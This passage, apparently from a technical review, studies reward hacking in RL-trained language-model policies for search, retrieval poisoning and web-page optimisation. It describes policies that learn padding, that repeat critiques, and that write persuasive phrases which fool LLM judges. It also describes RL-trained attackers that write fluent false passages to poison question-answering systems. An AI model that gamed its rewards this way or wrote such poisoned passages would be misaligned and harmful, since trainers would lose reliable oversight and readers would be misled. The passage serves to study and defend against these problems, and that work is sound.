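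The policy's starting point matters more. Gupta's search could keep any string that beat the previous one, however strange. A policy has to sample the intermediate texts, and a half-finished string of symbols is about as improbable as a finished one, a problem that padding doesn't have.

The KL penalty adds to this difficulty. Gupta's strings beat the relevant passages by 0.066 with E5 on the scientific claims. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies their relative probability by only $e^{0.66}$, or about 1.9. If the policy started with a one in ten million chance of writing such gibberish, the chance would still be negligible. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation can weaken this protection.)

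A policy can still learn gibberish gradually, because a few stray words after a fluent sentence are far more likely to appear in a sample than a whole passage of symbols. The captioning model trained on CLIP similarity, for example, wrote mostly readable captions but added endings such as "motion stance p". The second premise, that a policy can write useless texts that score highly, is therefore doubtful for the strings that gradient searches find but plausible for nonsense that builds up in small steps. Policies trained to attack have shown that the premise also holds for fluent but false text.

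### Policies trained to write poisoned documents

In *RIPRAG*, Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to attack question-answering systems. The model wrote documents meant to make a system give a chosen wrong answer, and the researchers added these documents to the system's collection. The researchers could see only whether the attack worked.

At first it rarely did, which left the policy with little to learn from, so the trainers added an intermediate reward for similarity. This reward used BM25 to measure how well the document's words matched the question, and by the paper's formula it was zero unless the document contained the wrong answer. The trainers capped this reward to prevent reward hacking.

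| Reward | Success on Natural Questions | Success on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success and similarity | 72% | 82% |
| Attack success only | 9% | 24% |
| Similarity only | 48% | 76% |

The similarity reward alone worked about as well as an earlier attack, which just inserts the question into a false document and succeeded on 52% and 75%. The policy needed feedback from the system it was attacking to do better. Lv and colleagues report that it learned to insert the question in its documents and to add text that steers the model writing the answer. One document gave the correct birth years of two authors, 1859 and 1933, but stated that the one born in 1933 was born first.

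Embeddings can play the same role as BM25. In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained three models with up to about 2 billion parameters to write false versions of real passages. The reward increased with the false passage's SimLM similarity to the query, relative to the real passage's, and with how much the two passages contradicted each other. A penalty discouraged the models from copying the query.

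On six collections not used in training, the policies' passages ranked first for about 80% of queries, compared with 49% for a larger model that received the same instructions but no training. The policies' passages had a perplexity between about 12 and 24, far below that of passages from gradient searches. They also ranked first for 84 to 89% of queries with a Cohere embedding model and 58 to 68% with a cross-encoder, neither of which was used in the reward. HotFlip's passages ranked first for 1% or less with both.

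Because of this difference in transfer, a trainer who checks a policy with a second encoder would probably catch gibberish that exploits the first encoder, but a fluent false passage could score well with both. When Huang and colleagues added such passages to the search results for 100 questions, the accuracy of two answering models fell from as high as 70% to about 30%.

These policies confirm that fluent, useless texts can outscore useful ones and that a small model can learn to write them for new queries. They don't support the third premise, that training reaches such texts before better ones, because the trainers deliberately rewarded falsehood. A reward for similarity alone would have been just as high for a true passage with the same similarity score.

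### Drift under an innocent reward

A policy might also start writing adversarial passages even when its trainer only wants useful documents. The attack studies don't show how likely this is, because they either rewarded the attack or searched for it directly.

Something similar has happened in translation. Yan and colleagues rewarded a model with BLEURT, and it ended up producing the same hotel review for many different sentences. But no retriever was involved, and a cosine reward would have limited how well one text could score.

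The closest evidence for retrieval comes from the policies that rewrote documents or added rationales to them. Search improved on average in the main experiments of both Uzan and colleagues and Lei and colleagues, and neither team reports a drift into adversarial passages. Uzan and colleagues' main reward included negative queries, which discouraged such a drift, but search also improved in a version that rewarded only similarity to a document's own queries. These results are reassuring, but an average can hide a few documents that turn up in searches they don't answer. It is still unknown whether an innocent retrieval reward can teach a policy to write such documents.

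## Documents that compete for rank

When the owner of a collection trains a policy to rewrite its documents, as with DocOpt, the reward can include the harm a rewrite does to searches that should return other documents. A web publisher has no reason to include that harm, because it wants its own page on top and a page can only rise in the ranking if another falls. Competing pages also keep changing, so a policy trained against the current collection may later face different texts.

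### Three publishers and one phrase

Suppose three shops publish guides to hiking boots, and a search engine ranks the guides by similarity to the query. Suppose also that adding the phrase "expert-tested top picks" raises any guide's similarity by 0.05 but gives readers no information.

| Step | Guide A | Guide B | Guide C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | A, B, C |
| B adds the phrase | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.58 | B, A, C |
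| C adds the phrase | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 | B, C, A |
| A adds the phrase | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | A, B, C |

Every edit raised its author's rank, yet the final order is the same as the first and all three guides are slightly worse. A or B would drop to last place if it alone deleted the phrase, so neither will delete it. A's rank also fell twice while its text stayed the same, whereas a similarity reward would have stayed at 0.62 throughout.

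The same competition can improve the texts, depending largely on what the ranker favours. If the search engine favoured guides that list each boot's weight and price, all three shops would add that information. Their order would again end up unchanged, but readers would be better off.

### Copying the winner

Researchers have studied this kind of competition by having students take part in it. Each student edits a document for a given query, sees how an undisclosed ranker orders everyone's versions, and edits again. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) report in *CSP* that students in the earliest competitions tended to copy content from the highest-ranked documents. This is sensible, because past rankings are their only evidence of how the ranker scores documents.

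Imitating the top-ranked document also spreads the features that earned its rank, including any that the ranker rewarded by mistake. *Driving the Herd* (2021) describes how a search engine could steer publishers by giving them a top-ranked document to imitate.

Language models converge too. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues ran 30-round competitions between models and compared them with a seven-round student competition. The models reduced the variety of the texts more than the students did, even though their prompts told them to stay close to their original documents. This may be partly because all the players in a competition were copies of one model with different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

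When publishers compete for one query, they can reach a point where none gains from further editing, as happened with the hiking guides. Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues (2024) proved in *Competitive Retrieval* that there may be no such point when publishers compete for several queries with the same document. Suppose two publishers compete for three queries, and for each query the document that devotes more of its text to it ranks first. If one publisher splits its text 40%, 30% and 30%, the other can ignore the first query, write 50% on each of the others, and win both. The first publisher can then switch to 25%, 0% and 75%, which wins the first and third queries. Any split loses two queries to some other split, so the editing can continue indefinitely. In the paper's model, adding text on a query stops helping beyond a certain amount. With two publishers and more than two queries, a stable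 outcome exists only if a single document can fit that amount for all but one of the queries.

Their own student competitions used several queries on the same topic. The students again imitated highly ranked documents, though less when they could use generative AI tools.

### Training on simulated competitions

In *RLRF*, short for Reinforcement Learning from Ranker Feedback, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to about 9 billion parameters to win these competitions. They first had five copies of an untrained model compete for 30 rounds on each of 450 queries. From one early round of each game, they kept the prompt $x$, the top-ranked document $y^+$ and the bottom-ranked document $y^-$. They then trained the model with a weighted version of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, whose basic loss is

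$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss falls when the policy $\pi$ raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the loser's. Unlike GRPO, DPO learns from a fixed set of texts, so the ranker doesn't score new texts from the policy during training. For comparison, the researchers also trained on pairs made without a competition, by having a model revise a document five times and keeping the best- and worst-ranked revisions.

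The opponents were untrained models using the best prompts from earlier work, which had already outperformed students at single-round editing. Each round had five players, so a player would win 20% of rounds by chance. Against opponents built on other language models, a Mistral model trained on simulated competitions won 60% of rounds, while the best opponent won 11%. The version trained without competitions won 29%. The researchers tried more training set-ups on Mistral than on the other models, and 60% is the best of those results. After training on competitions, Gemma won 34%, Qwen won 33%, and Llama won 24%, which matched its best opponent.

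Much of Mistral's advantage depended on the ranker, an unsupervised version of the encoder E5. When a supervised E5, Contriever or BM25 ranked the documents instead, the same model won only 27 to 29% of rounds. A model trained on Contriever's rankings won 44 to 58% of rounds with the other three rankers. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, similarly found that a language model was less able to promote a document when a different language model did the ranking.

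The opponents revised their texts during each game after seeing the rankings, but nobody retrained them. Three crowd workers also judged whether documents from the first and last rounds were relevant. The relevance figures below are the average number of workers who judged a document relevant.

| Training data and opponents | Trained model's wins, round 1 → 30 | Its relevance, round 1 → 30 | An opponent's relevance, round 1 → 30 |
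|---|---|---|---|
| No competition, other models | 50% → 22% | 2.73 → 2.97 | 1.83 → 2.80 |
| Competitions, other models | 68% → 66% | 2.73 → 2.80 | 1.83 → 2.77 |
| Competitions, untrained copies | 88% → 72% | 2.73 → 2.23 | 1.83 → 2.30 |

Without competitive training, the model lost nearly all its advantage as the opponents caught up, but the competitively trained model kept winning even after its documents were no longer more relevant than an opponent's. Those documents may have had merits that a yes-or-no relevance judgment misses, but the model may also have learned to raise E5's scores in ways that don't help readers. The weak results with other rankers fit the second explanation but don't prove it.

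Mordo and colleagues also measured faithfulness, using a model that checks whether the original document supports each sentence of the new one. A score of 1 means that the new sentences are as well supported as the original's own. In a single round of editing, the trained Mistral scored 0.408, the untrained one 0.350 and students 0.788. Training therefore didn't cause Mistral's low faithfulness, but it didn't fix the problem either, and the reward didn't include faithfulness. An untrained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.936 and promoted its documents slightly more than the trained Mistral did, so good rankings don't require unfaithful editing.

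### Rewriting pages for AI answers

Google's AI Overviews and similar services write an answer from several web pages and cite some of them. Generative engine optimisation means rewriting a page so that these answers use it more. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of the practice. In the paper that named it, GPT-3.5 received the top five Google results for each query, with one page rewritten. Visibility was the page's share of the words in the answer, with more weight on early passages. Adding quotations raised this share from 19.3% to 27.2%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The five shares sum to 100%, so a gain for one page reduces the combined share of the other four.

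Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, trained a policy for this task. Their system, AutoGEO, has language models compare the most and least visible pages for thousands of queries and turn the differences into rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively. A small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters first imitates rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then trains with GRPO on the reward

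$$R=\tilde R_{\mathrm{visibility}}+\tilde R_{\mathrm{rules}}+\tilde R_{\mathrm{meaning}}$$

The visibility term measures how much of the answer draws on the page and how early. The rules term is the share of rules that the rewrite follows, as judged by a language model. The meaning term rewards a rewrite for keeping the original page's key points without contradicting them. The trainer standardises each term within a group of rewrites, which gives the three terms equal weight.

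The reward only partly protects meaning. A rewrite that is two standard deviations above average on visibility and one below on meaning still earns a positive reward if it is average on rules. The meaning term checks for omissions and contradictions, so an invented statistic could pass if it contradicts nothing on the page.

The small model raised a page's visibility from 20.2% to 38.5% on a set of open-ended research questions, with Gemini writing the answers. The best earlier rewriting method reached 27.8%. Removing the meaning term lowered visibility slightly, to 37.8%, but Wu and colleagues don't report faithfulness without it, so the test doesn't show how much the term protected faithfulness.

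The reward had no term for the usefulness of the answers. Wu and colleagues tested usefulness afterwards and concluded that the rewrites preserved it. That is mostly right for Gemini, whose answers to the research questions improved slightly in clarity, from 60.1 to 61.5, and covered as many key points as before. But when Claude wrote the answers, precision, a measure of faithfulness to the sources, fell from 96.5 to 84.9.

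### When competitors rewrite too

AutoGEO's tests changed one page and left its competitors unchanged. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, varied how many pages used the same method and measured how early the answer cited each page. Even when only one page used a method, just three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant gain. The best method moved a shopping page up by 0.36 places on average, whereas putting the page first in the language model's input moved it up by 2.77. The gains from the methods that worked shrank towards zero as more pages adopted them. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because pages can't all move up the same list, and it doesn't show whether the pages got better or worse.

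If common methods lose their value, the best choice should depend on what competitors have done. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), using five pages per query and 15 rewriting strategies, which can be combined in 32,768 ways. For each training case, they tried up to 50 combinations and measured the page's visibility. They then used DPO to train a small selector model to read all five pages and choose a combination for one of them. Another model then rewrote that page. The simulated competitors added quotations, followed AutoGEO's rules or used random combinations.

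| Strategy for the target page | Visibility when no competitor rewrites | Average as 0 to 80% of pages are competitors' rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Making the page concise | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| Structured formatting | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| Adding quotations | 22.0% | 19.6% |
| AutoGEO's rules | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| Combination chosen by the selector | 32.6% | 29.9% |

When gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers, conciseness was the best single strategy without competition, but structured formatting was better on average once competitors rewrote their pages. With Llama 3.3, adding quotations was the best single strategy in both conditions, so the effect of competition varies with the answering model. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had already found in *AgenticGEO* that the best strategy varies with the page's content, but their system doesn't look at competitors. It reached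 28.0% without competition and 25.2% with it.

As the share of pages rewritten by competitors rose from zero to 80%, the selector's visibility fell by 11.4%, the smallest drop of any method. But the competitors rewrote their pages before the selector acted and never responded to it. The experiment therefore shows how to beat a particular set of rivals, but it doesn't test what happens when every publisher has such a selector.

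The gains also came with a large drop in faithfulness to the original page, from 8.29 without rewriting to 4.90 with the selector, compared with 6.58 for AutoGEO's rules. Sourirajan and colleagues argue that the measure penalises true additions as well as invented ones, and the answers did cover more key points (7.48 against 6.60). Their prompts also prohibited fabricated quotations and sources. Only fact-checking the additions would show how many were true.

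### Better pages, poorer collections

Ranking incentives can improve individual pages. In the *RLRF* competitions, the untrained opponents' documents became more relevant over 30 rounds of competing against other models. Honest rewriting can also beat manipulation. Wu and colleagues tested two attacks that plant instructions for the answering model in a page. Visibility reached only about 31%, and the answers became less clear and insightful.

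It is less certain that such pages are also easier to find. Martinez describes a test that included the search stage, where rewriting the main text made pages 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results and lowered their final citations by 6%. A rewrite that makes the answering model more likely to cite a page can therefore also keep the page from reaching that model. There is little evidence from real traffic. One website's visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after it optimised some pages, but visits to the pages it had not changed rose 3.5-fold.

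A collection can also become less useful even as each page in it improves. If five publishers copy the same excellent guide, a reader who opens one result gets good information, but a reader who wants a second opinion finds the same guide again. Martinez proposes judging a rewrite by whether it preserves the facts, uses real evidence, contains no hidden instructions and discloses its commercial purpose. All five copies could pass these tests, because each page is judged separately.

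A ranker's designer can influence the variety of the collection. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues cite a game-theoretic result that ranking pages purely by their probability of relevance reduces the range of topics in the long run. For example, if most people who search for "jaguar" want the car, and pages about cars always fill the top places, publishers have little reason to write about the animal. Reserving a place for pages about the animal would encourage some publishers to write them. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) therefore evaluates rankers by whether publishers' edits settle down and how diverse the resulting documents are.

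## Hardening the reward

Hardening a reward makes high scores harder to reach without serving the true objective. Examples include rank rewards with negative queries, terms for grammar and length, a penalty for copying the user's query, and a scorer trained on adversarial passages. Trainers can also change how they combine several rewards, ignore low scores, use more than one scorer, or limit how far the policy moves. Each of these methods blocks only some exploits.

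### Gates

A good search query has to find the right passages, keep the user's meaning and be a clean line of text. If a trainer adds up scores for these three requirements, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A gate instead multiplies the main score by a factor that shrinks when another requirement fails.

Bansal and colleagues, whose cautious query rewriter did no better than the users' own questions, used two gates:

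$$R_{\mathrm{retrieval}}=g\cdot\gamma_{\mathrm{faith}}\cdot\gamma_{\mathrm{form}}$$

The retrieval score $g$ sums $1/\log_2(r+1)$ over the passages that contain an accepted answer, where $r$ is the passage's rank. The sum is divided by 2.13, the total for answers in all of the top three passages, and capped at 1. A single answer at rank 1 therefore scores 1/2.13, or 0.47. The faithfulness gate rises from 0.4 to 1 with the share of the question's content words and names that the rewrite keeps. The form gate starts at 1 and falls as low as 0.5 for faults such as chatter or words run together.

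A rewrite that puts an answer at rank 1 but runs over several lines has a form gate of 0.75 and gets a reward of 0.35. If it is instead a clean line but keeps none of the question's words, the faithfulness gate is 0.4 and the reward is 0.19.

Because the gates never reach zero, a high retrieval score can still offset unfaithfulness. For example, an unfaithful rewrite that fills the top three places with answers can outscore a faithful one that finds a single answer at rank 2. The weights in the sum are invented.

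| Reward | Unfaithful, answers at ranks 1 to 3 | Faithful, answer at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum: 70% retrieval, 20% faithfulness, 10% form | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Gates with the published minimums | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gates that can fall to zero | 0 | 0.30 |

The faithfulness gate also checks which words the rewrite keeps but not which it adds, so a query that repeats the question and then adds a guessed answer passes in full. A query stuffed with extra words to more than 240 characters loses only an eighth of its reward. Copying the question is the safest way to pass both gates, which may be why training on this reward alone achieved so little.

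Search improved when Bansal and colleagues added a second reward. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric for a language-model judge. One criterion is that the query be specific without keyword stuffing. When the rubric score made up 15% of the reward, the top three results contained an answer for 74.00% of questions, compared with 71.91% when the original questions were used as queries. Two outside judges, not shown the rubric, also gave slightly higher ratings to answers written from the retrieved passages.

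The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the cutoff used in training. When the researchers trained on the top ten results and tested on the top three, the gated reward alone gave 68.98%, which was worse than not rewriting, while adding the rubric gave 73.58%.

But the researchers added the rubric score instead of multiplying by it, which brings back the original problem. At the highest weight they tried, 45%, a query that finds nothing can earn 0.45 from the judge's rubric score alone. A clean, faithful query with an answer at rank 1 earns less than that if its rubric score is below about 0.43. Search improved at all three weights, so there is no sign that the policy exploited this.

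### What happens when rewards are added

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues compared ways of combining a reward for correct answers to math problems with a second reward that is easier to earn. In one experiment, the second reward went to responses under 200 tokens. In another, it went to any response whose final answer was negative, to imitate a flawed grader, though only about 5% of the true answers were negative. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters solved in at least one of four attempts.

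| Reward | Brevity, 4B | Average length, 4B | Negative answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 tokens | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 tokens | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 21.3% | 9 tokens | 61.6% | 4.0% |
| The lower of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 tokens | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| Gate on correctness | 58.1% | 175 tokens | 63.2% | 49.4% |

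When the rewards were added with equal weight, the policy stopped working out the problems and wrote only a guess, which always earned the brevity reward. Short answers were a reasonable goal, and short correct solutions existed.

GRPO can undo the obvious remedy of giving the second reward a small weight, because on hard problems the weight makes no difference. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight sampled responses are wrong, and one of them is short. If brevity counts for 10%, the short response gets 0.1 and the others get 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short response's advantage is about 2.6, the same as if brevity counted for 50%.

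Taking the lower of the two rewards fails for another reason. Long correct solutions receive no reward, so training does not reinforce them.

The gate that worked pays the second reward only when the answer is correct. If $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and $A$ is 1 when the response earns the second reward, then

$$R=C\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12A\right)$$

A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. This formula has the same structure as Bansal and colleagues' form gate, including the minimum of 0.5. If the minimum were zero, the formula would reduce to $C\times A$, which equals the lower of the two when both rewards are pass-or-fail.

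A trainer therefore has to set each gate's minimum according to how useful a failing output would still be. A verbose answer is still useful, so a brevity gate should leave it some reward. A query about the wrong subject is useless however well it retrieves, which is a reason to let a faithfulness gate fall to zero. Li and colleagues' experiments covered only mathematics and programming, so the best minimum for a query rewriter is an open question.

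Many retrieval scores are continuous rather than pass-or-fail. For such scores, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) recommends multiplying the rewards, which acts as a soft gate. If the main score is 0.9, raising the second score from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.45 to the product, but if the main score is 0.1, it adds only 0.05. GRPO can also weaken this protection. When every text in a group has a main score of 0.1, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the 0.1, and the second score alone decides which text the update favours.

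*H$^2$R* (2026) compares strict and soft gates on mathematics problems. The strict gate gave incorrect answers no reward for their reasoning. Accuracy was 45.65% with the strict gate, 41.30% with the soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so if the test had only 46 problems, the strict gate's lead is two or three problems. The share of incorrect answers with a high reasoning score was 0% with the strict gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 34.2% with no gate. This is stronger evidence that rewarding the reasoning behind wrong answers trains a policy to produce such reasoning.

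### What a gate cannot do

Making rewards depend on correctness gives the policy nothing to learn from if its answers are almost never correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the model raised its reward by getting worse. The trainer fixed this by scaling the reward for good behaviours by the answer's correctness. This worked because correctness was measured with F1, which gave partial credit on enough attempts. For harder tasks, the guide suggests first training the model on examples or starting with easier problems.

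The same difficulty arises when the gate depends on retrieval. Before training, Bansal and colleagues checked how often rewards differed within a group of eight rewrites. They differed in 6.5% of groups with a simple hit-or-miss reward, 17.5% with Jiang and colleagues' tiers, and 41.4% with the gated reward. The graded retrieval score and the minimums both help produce these differences, so a stricter gate could remove some of the training signal.

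Removing a gated reward altogether can also do harm. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a judge that can look things up before it rates a long answer. The judge earns a reward for using its tools only if its final judgment is correct. It searched too much when this reward was not gated, and too little when there was no reward for tool use.

A gate on correctness doesn't stop a policy from padding a correct answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with a reward for diverse answers, the policy solved the problem and then added irrelevant text, and such responses would all pass the gate.

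### Thresholds

A threshold sets the reward to zero for any text whose similarity is too low. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used one to improve a model's Tibetan. If $s$ is the cosine between the policy's text and a reference, the reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{sim}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le\tau\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s>\tau\end{cases}$$

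They set the threshold $\tau$ to the similarity that counted as minimally adequate after a short round of imitation training, but don't give its value. If $\tau$ were 0.56, a text with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would earn nothing and one with a cosine similarity of 0.78 would earn 0.5.

A threshold should reduce the reward for stock texts. One text can't be very close to many different references, by the earlier argument about average cosines, so a high enough threshold gives a stock text no reward most of the time.

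A threshold can also discourage vagueness. In the earlier image search with two equally likely targets, a neutral query had a cosine of 0.96 with either target, while a query that committed to one had a cosine of 1 if it was right and 0.83 if it was wrong. The neutral query had the higher average. With a threshold of 0.95, the neutral query earns about 0.16 and the committed one earns 0.5 on average. But any threshold below about 0.92 still favours the neutral query, so the trainer has to set a high one, and a weak policy will then produce many groups in which nothing earns a reward.

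Above the threshold, padding still raises the reward. The rescaling doesn't help when similarity is the only reward, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the reward's scale.

In the Tibetan study, the rescaling did affect the balance with a second reward, for writing in one language. The encoder handled both Tibetan and Chinese, so it could give high scores to a mixture of the two. Zhang and colleagues call the language reward a hard constraint, but they added it to the similarity reward, with weights of 1.0 for language and 1.5 for similarity. A mixed text would need a similarity reward more than two thirds of a point higher than a pure text's to earn a higher total. That is rarely possible, so the sum behaves much like a hard constraint.

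Training improved both tasks:

| Measure | After brief imitation training | After reinforcement learning | Imitation training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation, similarity to the reference | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Headlines, overlap with the reference | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines, similarity to the reference | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |

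BLEU was not part of the reward, so its rise is good evidence against exploitation. Plain imitation still produced better translations, even by the measure that reinforcement learning had maximised, and GPT-5.2 preferred them 59.2% of the time, against 33.5% for those of the model trained on similarity. For headlines, which allow more freedom, GPT-5.2 preferred the model trained on similarity, by 51.2% to 35.1%. That model also kept more of its Chinese reading ability after the translation training.

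The researchers never trained without the threshold, so how much it contributed is unknown. When they trained the policy on similarity and BLEU without the language reward, similarity to the reference fell from 0.618 to 0.231, and the outputs often mixed the two languages.

A threshold that sets low rewards to zero may be most useful when low scores are unreliable. In code repair, a trainer can reward a patch for resembling the one a programmer wrote. For a model with 14 billion parameters, setting rewards below 0.5 to zero raised the share of bugs fixed from 41.2% to 41.6% when the reward compared the patches' wording, but lowered it from 42.3% to 42.1% when another language model judged whether the patches meant the same. A likely reason is that two good patches can share few words, so low overlap is weak evidence of a bad patch. However, both changes are too small to establish that the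 threshold's effect depends on the type of reward.

### Paying for each match once

Thresholds don't prevent a policy from earning the same reward repeatedly. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding and heating food in a simulated kitchen. The method uses a cross-encoder to compare the steps of each failed attempt with those of a successful attempt at the same task. A step in the failed attempt earns credit if it is similar enough to one in the successful attempt. Each successful attempt's step can give credit only once, and the credit has to move forward through that attempt, so a policy that walks to the fridge ten times earns credit for only one visit.

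With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from 86.7% to 93.7% on the household tasks and from 65.0% to 74.8% on a simulated shopping site. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule against repetition. Xu and colleagues also use the longest successful attempt as the reference, so a policy could learn pointless steps.

The same rule would have helped Wang and colleagues, whose policy learned to repeat critiques. In the earlier example, the human made two critiques, and the policy raised its F1 from 0.33 to 0.58 by repeating one matching critique seven times in a list of ten. If each human critique could match only one of the policy's, F1 would fall to 2×1/(10+2), or 0.17.

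### Several scorers

A trainer can average the scores of several encoders or judges, hoping that a text that exploits one won't exploit the rest. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a theorem showing that averaging reward models drawn from one distribution, such as those from repeated training runs, brings the proxy closer to the true reward.

The benefit depends on how far the scorers' errors differ. If $K$ scorers have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

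$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging four scorers halves the typical error if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only 8%, and adding more scorers barely helps.

Experiments on attacks suggest that encoders share some errors but not others. Gibberish built with gradients for one encoder hardly ever worked on another, so averaging two encoders' scores should make it much less rewarding. But all six bi-encoders tested by Fayyaz and colleagues scored a short text that repeated the subject's name above a long one that contained the answer, and Huang and colleagues' fluent false passages also worked on encoders not used in training. Averaging would leave those exploits nearly as rewarding as before.

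Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested averaging with language-model judges. They trained a policy on school mathematics problems, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge answered "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The judge never saw the true answer. Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in longer runs it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and to write that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

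The researchers then averaged the logarithms of the probabilities given by four judges from different model families. One judge was the policy itself, which changed during training, and the other three were fixed. Averaging logarithms meant that one low probability could greatly reduce the reward. If three judges gave 0.99 and the fourth gave 0.01, the reward would be the same as if all four had given 0.31. Accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

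Showing the judge the true answer worked better. With true answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. So few can be enough because the losses they produce are much larger than the gains on other problems. Suppose an empty but persuasive response raises the judge's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 when the true answer is hidden, which raises its logarithm by 0.095. When the true answer is shown, the probability might instead fall to 0.0001, which lowers the logarithm by about 9. A loss of 9 on 1% of problems nearly cancels a gain of 0.095 on the rest. Ordinary GRPO would shrink these large losses by dividing by the standard deviation, but Rentschler and Roberts left out that step.

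A trainer who rewards similarity could have people label a small share of the training queries and use a rank reward for those. Labeled and unlabeled queries would look the same to the policy, so vague wording would risk a low reward on any query. The logic is the same as in the mathematics experiment, but this method needs its own test.

### Limits on the policy

A trainer can restrict the policy instead of improving the reward, usually with a KL penalty. The penalty is good at excluding text that the reference model would almost never write, as the earlier calculation for gibberish showed.

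Padding is a harder case. Suppose the reference model adds a generic phrase to one query in 50, and the phrase raises the cosine by 0.02. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2, so the phrase appears in about one query in 41. In theory, then, the penalty limits padding too.

GRPO changes this because it divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. If the cosines in a group have a standard deviation of 0.01, a gain of 0.02 counts as 2. The odds are then multiplied by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million, and the phrase ends up in almost every query. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation changes during training, but it fits the case of the image-search query rewriter that learned to write "atmosphere and mood" even though Zhang and colleagues' training objective included a KL penalty.

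A trainer could raise the penalty weight β to compensate, but the penalty applies to useful changes as well as padding. Adding such a penalty to *QueStER* lowered its average search score.

KL divergence can also help identify exploitable rewards. Li and colleagues use it to decide which of several rewards should control the gate. They train the policy briefly on each reward alone and choose the reward that moves the policy least from the original model, reasoning that an exploit usually requires behaviour the original model rarely showed. In their mathematics experiments, the easily exploited rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness reward did.

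The divergence between the new policy and the old model depends on which one's texts it is measured on. Suppose half of the new policy's answers follow a pattern that appeared in one in a million of the old model's answers. The divergence is about 6.2 when measured on the new policy's texts, or about 13.1 if the pattern began at one in a trillion. Measured on the old model's texts, it is 0.69 in both cases, because the old model almost never wrote the pattern.

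This test could miss exploitation of a similarity reward. Generic phrases are ordinary text, so a policy can learn to pad its queries with them without moving very far. Li and colleagues warn that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the true objective.

### Trusted-direction projection

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the direction in which the policy's weights can change. They began by comparing a run that exploited its reward with one that didn't. In the clean run, the main direction of change at update 80 was close to that at update 20, with an average similarity of around 0.8. In the other run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

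Their method first trains the model for a few steps on clean examples and records how each weight matrix changes. It keeps the $K$ output directions in which the matrix changed most, as the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient $G$ with

$$G'=U\Lambda U^{\top}G$$

where $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the directions that mattered most in the clean training. If there were just two directions and the clean training had moved only along the first, a gradient of (3, 4) would become (3, 0).

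They tested this on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the policy earn reward without solving the problem. True reward is the score without the loophole.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
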